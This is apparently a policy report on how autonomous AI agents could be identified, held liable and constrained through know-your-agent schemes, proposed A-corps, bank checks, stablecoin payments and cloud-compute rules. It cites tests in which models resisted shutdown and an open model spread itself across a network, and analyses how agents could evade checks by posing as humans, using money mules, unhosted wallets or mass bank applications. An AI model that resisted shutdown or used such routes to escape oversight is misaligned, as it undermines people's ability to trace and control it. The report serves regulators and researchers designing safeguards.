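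### How a know-your-agent check works

Know-your-agent (KYA) schemes check which agent is acting, who answers for it and what it is allowed to do. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, sets out three checks for every request that matters, for example when a customer has told an agent to move her to a cheaper energy tariff.

The energy supplier first checks who runs the agent. The operator signs the request with a secret key, and the supplier rejects any request without a valid signature. Next the supplier reads the customer's permission, which states what the agent may do, how much it may spend and until when. It rejects the request if the permission doesn't cover this exact action, has expired or has been cancelled. Finally the supplier applies its own limits, whatever the customer allowed. It may cap the amount, or ask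 the customer to confirm anything unusual or irreversible. If the request passes, the supplier makes the change and sends the customer a receipt, so that she can challenge what the agent did.

The supplier also has to keep logs and be able to revoke an agent's credentials quickly, and South explains why both get harder as agents become more independent. A long job can outlast the temporary credentials the agent received at the start. An agent may also hand work to other agents, and no clear mechanism exists for narrowing the permission at each handover. Users could face thousands of approval requests and start approving them by reflex.

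A bank's KYC check establishes who the customer is, but not what the customer told an assistant to do, so that part of KYA is new. The signature adds less, because it identifies the operator, which may be a large AI company with millions of users. The supplier learns which human is behind the agent only if the operator knows and discloses it. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Natasha Blycha and six colleagues, similarly argues that current protocols can show that a system authorised an agent, but not who bears legal responsibility for it.

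### What companies were piloting by November 2026

Daly describes two pilots. In the first, which is live, Visa works with two business-payment firms, BILL and Billtrust. An agent starts paying an invoice that the buyer has approved, Billtrust recognises the agent through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, and BILL completes the payment. In the second, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, let an agent belonging to the South Korean card company Hyundai Card manage the euros in a Frankfurt account. When the agent asked to exchange currency, an agent on the Kinexys side checked its identity and compared the request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had digitally signed, then made the trade, passed it to a human or refused. The partners have completed only the first phase of this second pilot.

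Mastercard's part is at an earlier stage. According to *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026), Ant International, a payments company in the Chinese Ant Group, announced in September that it was working with Mastercard and Visa on a common framework to let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise one another's trusted agents. The companies are using an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. If they succeed, they will have dealt with Munday's complaint that the identity schemes do not work together.

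None of these projects tests whether KYA can stop a bad agent. Every principal in the two pilots is a company with a contract and a reputation that wants the other side to recognise its agent. Daly judges them to be far from the point where agents could choose suppliers, negotiate terms and pay on their own. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects the bolder experiments to happen in decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on blockchains), because software can take part there without anyone opening an account for it.

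### Counting agents, and the A-corp

KYA ties an agent's act to an operator and a user. Arbel and colleagues think the law must also be able to penalise agents directly, because the human in charge will often be dead, abroad, unable to pay or not at fault. People use agents to avoid making every decision themselves, so even a careful owner won't foresee everything an agent does. Arbel's group compares punishing only owners to a system in which Walmart could be liable for an employee's murderous rampage but the employee could not. They don't claim that an AI would feel a penalty, but a system that pursues goals needs money and compute, so a credible threat to take those away should change what it does.

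The penalty has to fall on the right agent, so it matters how agents are counted. Arbel's group imagines identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to whatever either does. Nobody knows which pair the copies of an AI model resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which models that already resisted being shut down did so more when told that no other copy existed. They conclude that some models may care about their copies' survival as well as their own, but a reaction to one sentence in a prompt is weak evidence.

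Under the proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a court would not need to know how many copies of an AI took part in an act. An A-corp is a registered legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders must disclose who owns it, and a change of owner takes effect only once someone records it publicly. One AI receives a master key and can issue tokens that give other AIs limited authority. In the story of the slow home internet, the assistant could give one copy a token to inspect the network settings and another a token to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything signed with the key or a token as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp could not plead that a subordinate had exceeded its orders.

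Arbel's group expects the AIs in charge of an A-corp to police one another, because a careless grant of authority could cost it its assets. AIs that chose badly would run out of money and stop. No A-corps exist yet to test this prediction, and many badly run human companies last for decades.

A bank dealing with an ordinary company looks it up in a state register, identifies its managers and contacts them to confirm that they have authority. With an A-corp, the steps would be:

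1. The agent sends a request signed with its private key.
2. The bank looks up the A-corp in a national register, which lists its public keys, and checks that the signature matches.
3. The bank checks the limits recorded for that key, such as payments up to $10,000, in one market, until a certain date.
4. If the request exceeds a limit, it fails, as a card payment does above the cardholder's limit.

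The check would take a fraction of a second. Web browsers already use the same method billions of times a day to confirm that a site is genuine. The bank wouldn't normally need the owner's name, which would be disclosed only if investigators required it.

An A-corp would help with the agent that sells market reports after its operator's death. The operator's stake would presumably pass to the heirs, investigators could start from the register, and a court could take the A-corp's money during the investigation. It would help much less if the registered owner were a stranger paid to sign the form.

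### Who pays when the agent can't

An A-corp has limited legal personality, meaning the law treats it as a person for certain purposes, such as being sued. No jurisdiction gives AI agents this status yet, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that the European Union has withdrawn a proposal for "electronic personhood".

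The standard objection to AI personhood is that it would protect the humans behind the AI from liability. Suppose the report-selling agent's A-corp holds $5,000 and causes a customer to lose $80,000. The customer can win in court and still be $75,000 short. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims could end up suing AI defendants with no assets while the companies that profit escape liability. It quotes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who thought it "difficult to justify treating someone as essentially immune" merely for using a robot.

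Arbel and colleagues nevertheless favour limited liability, under which owners usually lose no more than their stake. They argue that punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nobody, and that limited liability would encourage people to register. Courts could still make owners pay from their own money if they had given the A-corp too little capital, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. Anyone who ordered the wrongdoing, or negligently built the system that did it, would also remain liable. A court might find that the $5,000 A-corp had too little capital, but the customer would also have to argue that point in court.

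Other proposals would make money available in advance. Leibo and colleagues take their model from the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master let a slave manage and that capped the master's liability. An agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three tiers of registration. The first gives an agent an identifier, the second adds legal protections, and the third requires a surety bond, which is money pledged against future claims. With a $100,000 bond, the customer in the example would recover everything. *Toward Web 4.0* also reports Baeyaert's proposal to recognise AI for limited purposes but leave final liability with humans. Combining a bond with human liability seems the best answer to Cuéllar's worry, because the bond would pay first and the human would owe the rest.

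But if an insurer charged 2 percent a year for that bond, the agent would pay about $167 a month out of the $300 it clears. That would give small operators a reason not to register.

Keeping humans liable is also harder than it sounds. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt on a perverse incentive in the law of agency. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has, so an operator might escape liability by not controlling the agent. Kolt would instead share liability among those who design, deploy and use agents, according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. Blycha and colleagues would register each agent as a legal object rather than a legal person, much as a state registers a ship, and tie it to an identified person or company.

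### Companies that software may already control

Some lawyers think software could run a company without a new legal form. Shawn Bayern has argued since 2015 that existing law allows a company's founding documents to put a program in charge of its decisions, and that such a company could continue with no human members. Lynn LoPucki accepted much of this in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) but found it alarming. According to Arbel and colleagues, LoPucki thought companies run by algorithms would be useful mainly for crime and wanted to ban them. LoPucki also feared that they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least.

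American law gives both some support. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but the limited liability company, a popular alternative, needs no directors. Delaware and Wyoming also let people form one without naming its owners. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that members govern through software on a blockchain.

A company with no members still has to buy things, and if a US bank asked for its beneficial owner, it would have nobody to name. Arbel's group replies to LoPucki similarly. A software-run company that moved to a jurisdiction with lax rules would still want American customers and American compute, and the law could require it to register before getting either. An A-corp would also differ from the memberless company Bayern described, because its human owners would have to be on record. A registration requirement would work against companies that want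 American business, but it would do little about one that can operate on cryptocurrency and buy from sellers that don't check identity.

### Agents that show no credential

All of this depends on the agent presenting a credential, which an agent trying to hide won't do. Some agents run in the customer's own browser or phone, where the service may receive the same cookies and device signals as it would from the customer. South points out that agents working through the screen bypass the controls on requests from programs. Bot-detection software may sometimes flag clicks as probably automated, but Loosemore says it can't reliably determine whether the customer authorised them.

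Loosemore therefore advises organisations to prepare for two futures. In one, agents declare themselves and KYA works. In the other, many agents look just like people, and KYA covers only those that volunteer or have to use it. For the second, he would require a spending cap, a fresh confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action, whoever seems to be at the keyboard. A service should treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, "not proof that a human performed the action".

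A confirmation request works well against an agent whose principal has died. Suppose the agent tries to move $2,000 from the principal's account and the bank sends a request to the principal's phone. Nobody answers, so the transfer doesn't go through, even if the bank never suspects an agent. The request would be useless if the agent could read the phone's messages, and a hidden principal or a go-between can approve it. Loosemore's limits also don't stop an agent from making many small payments under the cap. They reduce the damage from any one act but don't identify who is responsible.

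Desai and Riedl (2026) make a broader argument for controls of this kind. They object to imposing rules made for humans on software, and think ordinary software engineering already handles several of the worries. In a client-server system, one computer sends a request and another accepts or refuses it. They consider this arguably stronger than the way the law disciplines a human agent. A server can refuse a payment without anyone having to be identified or deterred. But it can refuse only what its owner has thought to forbid, and the victim of an act that gets through still needs someone to sue.

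### Refusing unregistered agents by default

Registration would matter more if services turned away unregistered agents. Werbach hopes registration can sustain itself without government mandates, because it would give insurers the information they need to cover agents, and owners would want the cover. Arbel and colleagues think market demand will fall short, partly because some people harmed by agents, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never chose to deal with them. They also argue that deceptive agents can present false credentials, and that some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity while others would rather not ask. They want the law to require agents to register before doing anything economically significant and to require businesses to check. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused.

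Blycha and colleagues also favour admitting only registered agents, and point out that states already treat companies, road vehicles and ships similarly. They admit that a register would not stop an agent from breaking into computers. They cite an Anthropic experiment, with the break-in step made trivial, in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. An agent like that has no owner to name. It could keep running, but every participating seller would refuse it when it tried to rent a server or sell its work, though the rule would have no effect outside those sellers. The benefit grows with the share of agents on the register, so they argue for requiring registration before unregistered agents become common.

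A refusal rule would at least simplify enforcement. A firm that found an undeclared agent using an account could close the account without first proving harm or finding the owner. The rule would also make honest agents easier to trace. Some platforms already come close to such a rule. Cloudflare's system for opening accounts, for example, will not start without a logged-in user.

A service can refuse an unregistered agent only if it knows it is dealing with one. Arbel's group promises that humans acting for themselves would face no new checks, so an agent could pose as a human, and a refusal rule gives it a strong reason to. Joint liability makes this worse. If a shop is liable for serving an undeclared agent that it took for a person, its safest policy is to make every customer prove they are human, so humans would face new checks after all. If the shop is liable only when the agent declares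 itself or is obviously a machine, the rule misses agents that hide well. South worries about the first outcome, a locked-down web, and hopes that reliable ways for agents to identify themselves can prevent it.

Arbel and colleagues offer a lighter version that would require registration only in high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. This version is easier to defend. Banks already ask every human customer for proof of identity, so an agent posing as a human to a bank would need a real person's account, not just a convincing browser session.

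## Banks, payments and cryptocurrency

An agent can use a bank only through the account of a real person or company, so this barrier is as strong as the bank's check on that customer. The US identification rule in the eCFR requires a bank to verify the customer's name, address and other details only "to the extent reasonable and practicable". The customer does not have to visit a branch, and the bank may confirm their identity without seeing any document. For a credit card, the bank can get the applicant's details from a third party.

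A company has to give the bank a physical location, such as its main place of business. The identification rule requires the bank to look into the people who control the company's account, including those who can sign for it, only when the bank can't verify the company by other means. The separate rule on beneficial owners is therefore the main obstacle to an agent using a company as a front.

### When a bank reports a customer

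Once an account is open, the bank must monitor it. Under a long-standing US rule, a bank must file a report when a transaction, or several taken together, comes to at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. The bank must also report a payment that has no apparent lawful purpose, or that is unusual for the customer, if it can find no reasonable explanation. It normally has 30 days to file, and it may not tell the customer.

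The agent that sells market reports would seldom trigger this rule, because its income is legitimate and its payments are small. After its operator's death, the most likely reason for suspicion is that the account's activity no longer fits the customer, but a bank that had seen the agent's transactions for a year might notice nothing unusual. Reporting the account wouldn't in itself close it, because the bank decides separately whether to keep the customer.

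European Union law is stricter than American law on timing and on small sums. A bank in the EU must normally verify a customer before the relationship begins. A member state may let the bank open the account earlier, provided that no money moves until the checks are complete. An American bank can let a customer use an account, on terms the bank sets, while verification is still under way. EU banks must also report suspicions regardless of the amount involved. Member states currently apply these rules through their own legislation, but from 10 July 2027 most of the rules will come from a single EU regulation that binds banks directly.

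### What happened when researchers wrote to 5,000 banks

The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested what banks do in practice when a stranger asks for an account (*Behavioral Institutionalism*, 2021). Under anti-laundering standards, banks should take more care with riskier customers, so the researchers set up companies that appeared to carry different levels of risk. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes twelve of them. Those in Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk baseline. Others came from tax havens (the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles), from countries with a reputation for corruption (Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh), and from Pakistan, which the researchers chose to signal a risk of terrorist financing.

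A research assistant then emailed each bank, under their real name, on behalf of one of the companies. The email truthfully described the company as a consultancy, since one of the three researchers owned it and did consulting work. It asked for an account that could send and receive international transfers, and asked which documents the bank would need. The researchers varied the stated turnover from $500,000 to $30 million and added wording to half the emails. For example, some mentioned the penalties for breaking the rules, and others said the owner would not reveal his identity.

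The researchers found about 5,000 banks through the directory of SWIFT, the payment-messaging cooperative, and approached each one three times, three months apart. They also wrote to about 7,000 firms that set up companies and help them get accounts. Before publishing, they described the experiment to 116 scholars of international political economy, who predicted that banks would react strongly to risk.

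The banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7 percent. Those that answered treated risky and harmless companies much alike. The Pakistani entities and the demand for secrecy had the clearest effects. Banks ignored or refused these emails more often, but those that stayed interested didn't ask for identification more strictly. Raising the turnover sixtyfold made no significant difference. The intermediary firms reacted to risk even less than the banks did.

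The researchers attribute this to routine. Large banks write a standard procedure for new accounts so that clerks won't improvise, which leaves little room for judging each customer. The 2021 draft called banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk, but the researchers' later accounts are milder and are the safer guide. The abstract filed with the study's data, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, describes banks as moderately responsive to risk, with small effects. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks distinguished only marginally between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all.

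A bank that ignores a dubious email may be screening it out, but most of the non-replies probably came from banks that never answer foreign emails. About 75 percent of the banks had also ignored an earlier, innocuous enquiry, and when the researchers tried to telephone 95 of these, they couldn't reach most of them. A bigger limitation is that the figures cover only what banks offered by email, and a bank that offered an account might still have refused it once the documents arrived.

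In about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents, the bank would accept the representative's documents instead of those of the company's real owner. A hidden principal therefore needs only a stand-in with a genuine passport. This is less useful to an AI agent with no human behind it, because even these banks required someone's passport.

Routine checks might work against an agent, because a bank that asks everybody for the same documents won't drop the request over a well-written email from a plausible company. But an agent can email every bank in the directory for almost nothing. At the reply rate in the experiment, 5,000 emails would bring about 1,100 replies, and the agent would need only one careless bank among them.

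Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by the British regulator in which more than half the banks had failed to make the extra checks required for high-risk customers. Some gave as their reason that the customers were "very nice".

### How much criminal money the authorities catch

Critics of the anti-laundering system usually point to how little money it recovers. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates its impact on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the underlying figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

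European figures are higher, though still low. Statewatch's *Crime pays well says Europol report* (2016) gives Europol's estimate that authorities in the EU provisionally seized or froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds from 2010 to 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1 percent. Agence Europe's *European ministers make better recovery of criminal assets a priority* has the most recent figure, from a January 2026 working paper by the Cypriot presidency of the EU. The paper estimated organised crime's income at €139 billion a year or more, and the share confiscated at under 2 percent. IFC Review's *FATF raises pressure on asset recovery* attributes a worldwide estimate of less than 1 percent to Interpol and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime.

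The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody knows how much criminals earn. Europol warned in *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* that many estimates of criminal proceeds are "mythical numbers". According to Paulic, in *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, Europol's 2023 report estimated the yearly proceeds of nine criminal markets at between €92 billion and €188 billion, which put seizures at 4.4 to 2.2 percent of proceeds. Both percentages imply seizures of about €4 billion, so the range comes from uncertainty about proceeds. Europol thought even the higher estimate too low, and on that basis put the true share below 2 percent.

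These figures cover only money that the authorities seized, not the people whom banks refused or the crimes that nobody attempted because the proceeds would have been too hard to use. If banks refused every launderer an account, there would be nothing to seize and the rate would be zero. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that identity checks at account opening fail. It is better evidence that criminals who get money into the system will probably keep it.

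### What the human record implies for an agent

Seizure on this scale would cost a self-sustaining agent little. At 2 percent, an agent that clears $300 a month would lose an average of $6 a month. Account closure is the greater threat, and the interception figures don't measure it.

Human criminals also have advantages that an agent lacks. They have faces and genuine passports, can spend cash, and can persuade or pay a relative to open an account. An agent with no human help would need a convincing forged document to get as far. Their success is therefore an overestimate of what an agent could do alone, but it may be a fair guide to what an agent could do with a money mule, a person who lets someone else's money pass through their account.

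Banks monitor accounts mainly for crime, which gives an agent that lawfully sells market reports an advantage over a criminal. Its activity may look odd, as Daly's example of a purchase at 3 a.m. suggests, but a bank that investigates will find a lawful business and customers who got what they paid for. The US identification rule does not require the bank to ask whether a human is operating the account.

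Bank checks would probably stop most agents from opening an account without human help. They would do much less to constrain an agent that already has access to an account, as long as its behaviour stays unremarkable.

### Paying without an account

An agent that can't get an account, or doesn't want to depend on one, can pay in cryptocurrency, but finding sellers has been difficult. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, started x402 to make it easy to sell to software. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's designers set aside in the 1990s for a kind of payment that didn't yet exist.

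Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between agents, describe the exchange. Suppose the report-selling agent wants one day's share prices and the seller charges a cent:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the data, as a web browser would ask for a page.
2. The server sends back the 402 code with payment instructions that a program can read, including the price and the address to pay.
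3. The agent's software approves a payment from its wallet by signing it with the wallet's private key.
4. The agent repeats the request with the payment attached.
5. The seller, or a payment service working for the seller, checks the signature and collects the money on the blockchain, and the server sends the prices.

The exchange can take a few seconds. The seller doesn't learn the buyer's name, and the buyer needs no account, subscription or card. The seller sees the buyer's wallet address and can refuse to serve it next time. The standard doesn't prevent sellers from also asking for a login.

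Mao and colleagues list data feeds, computing services and requests to other programs as examples of what an agent can buy this way. For services that run continuously, such as a stream of text from an AI model, they describe the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe wrote with Tempo, a blockchain built for payments. The agent puts money in escrow and signs a small voucher each time it uses more of the service, and the seller settles on the blockchain later. Stripe also vouches for human users in Cloudflare's system.

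Real use seems small. As of early 2026, Mao and colleagues found that x402 had early adopters and a growing collection of compatible software, but no formal standard. They judged MPP the most mature of the payment systems they examined, and several others were still drafts. The one sum they quote is an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in payments between agents on a platform called Virtuals, taken from a proposed standard for deals between agents. The proposal cites the figure as a warning, because the payments were made without escrow or any check that the seller had delivered, protections that matter to a buyer that can't sue.

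In August 2026 Allen and colleagues still thought cryptocurrency "lacks significant traction in the payments sector". They saw promise in it for payments by AI agents, because fees are low and an agent can hold a wallet without a human owner. But supporters had so far mostly shown that such payments are possible, and Allen and colleagues wanted them to measure the benefits over ordinary payment systems.

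### Where the identity checks come back

Governments have concentrated their cryptocurrency rules on the firms it passes through. In most large markets, exchanges that convert tokens into dollars must identify their customers, as must custodial wallet providers, which hold customers' private keys for them. The Travel Rule also requires these firms to pass on the names of the sender and recipient when they transfer tokens. According to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2026), which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, 83 percent of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed Travel Rule laws by July 2026, up from 73 percent a year earlier, but many were not yet supervising firms effectively under those laws.

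An agent can avoid these firms by holding its own keys in what regulators call an *unhosted* wallet and never converting its tokens. But a company that sells to the agent for stablecoins will usually still want dollars to pay staff and rent, so it has to identify itself to an exchange. The exchange then knows who the seller is, but may know only the wallet addresses of the seller's customers.

Stablecoin issuers have a stronger power. They control the program that records who holds their tokens, so they can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet, wherever the holder's computers are. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the standard-setter, published its *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* in March 2026. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, in *FATF targeted report on stablecoins and unhosted wallets*, the FATF recommends that countries require issuers to be able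 to freeze or destroy tokens, and to check customers who redeem them. Issuers would also use lists of wallets where appropriate.

A *denylist* blocks wallets that somebody has identified as dangerous, so an agent that nobody has noticed can keep using the token. An *allowlist* allows only approved wallets, so an agent without an approved principal could not receive the token. An allowlist would reproduce on the blockchain the identity check that banks make when opening an account. It would also remove most of what attracts people to stablecoins, so issuers are unlikely to adopt one for their main tokens unless governments insist.

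In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels doubt that freezing achieves much, since stablecoins remain popular with money launderers. FATF's 2026 figures partly support them. It reports that most of the illicit activity investigators identify on blockchains now involves stablecoins, and that a single Cambodian financial group laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025. But it also reports that a financial group with criminal links is developing its own stablecoin, designed to resist freezing. The group would have little reason to do this if freezing did not hurt criminals, and it would still have to find honest sellers willing to accept the new coin.

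Freezing has the same weakness as the emergency refusals Denton proposes, because someone must first identify the agent's wallet. Marino and Juels point out that pseudonymous addresses may make it hard to tell an agent's activity from a human's. People defrauded by an agent can report the address they paid, but nobody has a reason to complain about an agent that quietly sells reports.

### Stablecoin and crypto-account law in late 2026

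The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law passed in July 2025, takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It allows only approved issuers to issue payment stablecoins in the United States and requires them to hold reserves against every token. It also puts them under the same anti-money-laundering statute as banks, so they must identify their account holders. Most stablecoin holders have no account with the issuer, because they got their tokens from an exchange or from somebody who paid them.

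The Act also requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, or to block their transfer. An order must identify the tokens or accounts it covers with reasonable precision. The law thus provides a dependable way to cut off an agent once investigators have found its wallet. The Act also exempts direct transfers between two individuals acting for themselves. An AI agent isn't an individual, but nobody enforces that distinction when buyer and seller trade without a firm between them.

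The EU regulates crypto firms more strictly. Since the end of 2024, they have had to send the payer's and recipient's names with every transfer, however small. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from an unhosted wallet, the firm must check whether the customer controls that wallet. From July 2027, the new anti-money-laundering regulation will ban crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts or handling coins designed to hide their users.

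The European ban covers anonymous cryptocurrency accounts at firms, though people sometimes overstate it as a ban on anonymous cryptocurrency itself. It does not cover companies that supply wallet software but never control the customer's tokens. An agent that generates its own keys would therefore break no rule by having a wallet, but fewer European firms would be willing to deal with that wallet.

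### Living on stablecoins alone

Whether an agent could do without ordinary money in 2026 depends mostly on what it wants to buy.

| Purchase | With stablecoins alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds, software tools, queries to some AI models | Yes | Sellers that use x402 or MPP charge for each request |
| Computing power | From some sellers | Qu's group reports that more of them take cryptocurrency, but a seller can still ask for a name |
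| The strongest AI models, direct from their developers | Probably not | Developers and cloud companies sell them through customer accounts |
| A website through Cloudflare's agent system | No | A human must log in and accept the terms |
| Errands by people | Seldom | The lawyer who joined RentAHuman found that it paid through card and bank networks |
| Insurance or a surety bond | No | An insurer needs a legal person to insure |

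An agent that works only with software could probably meet its needs from the top two rows. It could buy data, run an open-weight model on a rented machine and sell the results. It would have trouble with anything that involves a physical object, a signature or a worker who wants wages in a bank account. The list supports Denton's claim that most things worth buying still belong to the regulated economy.

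Earning may be harder than spending. The report-selling agent's customers presumably pay by card, and a business needs a verified account to accept cards. Without that account, the agent could sell only to stablecoin holders, who would be other agents and cryptocurrency enthusiasts. The $3 million that changed hands on Virtuals gives a rough idea of how small this market is. Running a model continuously at a dollar an hour costs $8,760 a year, so $3 million would cover about 340 such agents for a year if they had no other expenses. The total across all platforms must be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to support a large population of agents.

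An agent could also earn income through speculation, which requires no customers. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths. People gave it a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency, and by promoting the coin, it helped push the value of its holding above $1 million. Few agents could count on repeating that, and an agent would have to sell such coins before it could pay for a server with the proceeds.

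Some agents could therefore operate using only stablecoins in 2026, but they would be limited to selling software services to a small market and would earn little unless they were lucky. More sellers may become available to them, because Stripe already lets ordinary merchants accept stablecoins and receive dollars without handling cryptocurrency. An agent could then buy from shops that do not use x402, but its payments would pass through Stripe, which is legally required to monitor for illicit money and can refuse a wallet.

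## Renting computers and registering domain names

An agent that can pay still has to find someone to rent it a computer. How much computing power it needs depends on whether it runs its own AI model.

Most agents send text over the internet to a model that runs in the data centres of its developer or a cloud company, and pay for each query. The agent itself is only the program that sends the queries, stores the answers and acts on them, so it fits on a small server that costs a few dollars a month. It needs two accounts, one with the company that hosts the server and one with the company that sells access to the model.

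An agent that runs an open-weight model can drop the second account, but it has to rent AI chips. One of Nvidia's advanced data-centre chips, the B300, rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). That is about $5,200 a month, so the agent that clears $300 a month from market reports could not afford even one. Small models run on cheaper hardware, but the largest need far more. A model whose files take up five terabytes even after compression would need roughly eight to twelve machines, each with eight of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

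The two kinds of agent also differ in how much their suppliers can see. A company that sells access to a model handles every word the agent sends, so it might notice that a customer's account is running with nobody in charge. Egan and Heim explain that a company that rents out chips knows the type of chip and the number of hours, because it bills for them, but confidentiality terms keep it from looking at what the customer does. Some providers sell "confidential compute", which makes looking technically impossible. The check at sign-up matters more for an agent with its own model, because the provider will learn little afterwards.

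### A threshold set for large training runs

Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme would have cloud providers count the calculations each customer buys, which they can work out from billing records without seeing any customer's data. The starting threshold would be the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models at the time. Providers would set themselves warnings, for example at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed an identity check would lose access.

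The proposed check on customers who rent computing is modelled on a bank's and in places goes further. A corporate customer would supply proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and senior managers. Its key staff and beneficial owners would give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers. The provider would compare all this with official registries, ask what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. Afterwards it would watch for usage that didn't fit the stated purpose, keep records of whom it had served or refused, and report customers who matched a government list of risk signs, such as funding from an unclear source.

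Egan and Heim want a new unit in the US Commerce Department to run the scheme and impose real penalties. They also want other countries to adopt matching rules, eventually under an international body like the FATF, so that customers don't move to countries with looser ones. The United States could press them to do so by threatening to withhold chips.

An agent would never face this check, because it needs only one machine. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. An agent renting one B300 around the clock would spend about $63,000 a year, so it would take almost 800 years to spend that much. Egan and Heim predicted that most customers would either cross the threshold from the start or never come close to it, and they counted this in the scheme's favour because it spares ordinary customers the paperwork. Orders above the threshold, unlike on-demand rentals of one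 machine, usually involve negotiation with a sales team, which has its own reasons to find out who is paying.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch agents would also catch nearly everyone who rents an AI chip. Egan and Heim reject monitoring on that scale because it would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. They also worry that large customers might evade the threshold by splitting a big project into pieces that each fall below it, as some bank customers split cash deposits, but this concern does not apply to an agent that rents one machine.

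### American rules before November 2026

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded that selling computing power over a network was not subject to its rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company barred from buying an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country.

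Concern about hackers, who also rent servers, led to a separate policy. A presidential order in January 2021 required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Three years later the department proposed a rule to do this in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule applied to "Infrastructure as a Service", the industry's term for rented servers, storage and networks. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that it also covered foreign resellers and would have required reports when foreign customers trained large AI models. The rule would have let the commerce secretary ban or restrict customers from particular countries. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*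 (2024), each provider would have had to set up a Customer Identification Program. American banking law already used that term.

Of the American measures, this proposal came closest to an identity check that an ordinary agent would encounter. It covered rented infrastructure in general, and Egan and Heim had the order behind it in mind for their lower tier of light checks. A provider would have had to ask every customer something to learn which were foreign, so even an agent renting a small server would have been asked who it was. But an American name might have been enough, and the agent whose American operator has died already has one on its account.

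Later measures concentrated on China and on large quantities of computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, included a warning sign for cloud companies that helped certain foreign firms train advanced models. The government never enforced the rule. In January 2026 the bureau required buyers under licences for some chip exports to China to run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Guidance in June confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where a company has its headquarters, not where it operates. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), a legal commentary, advised exporters to trace every customer's ultimate beneficial owners.

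### Whom the November rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, applies the headquarters test to customers who rent computing power. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies such companies with a "significant volume" of computing power. A data centre that starts doing so after it has received the chips also needs a licence, and one that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027 to get one. Shops and social networks that use the chips for recommendation systems are exempt.

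According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit.

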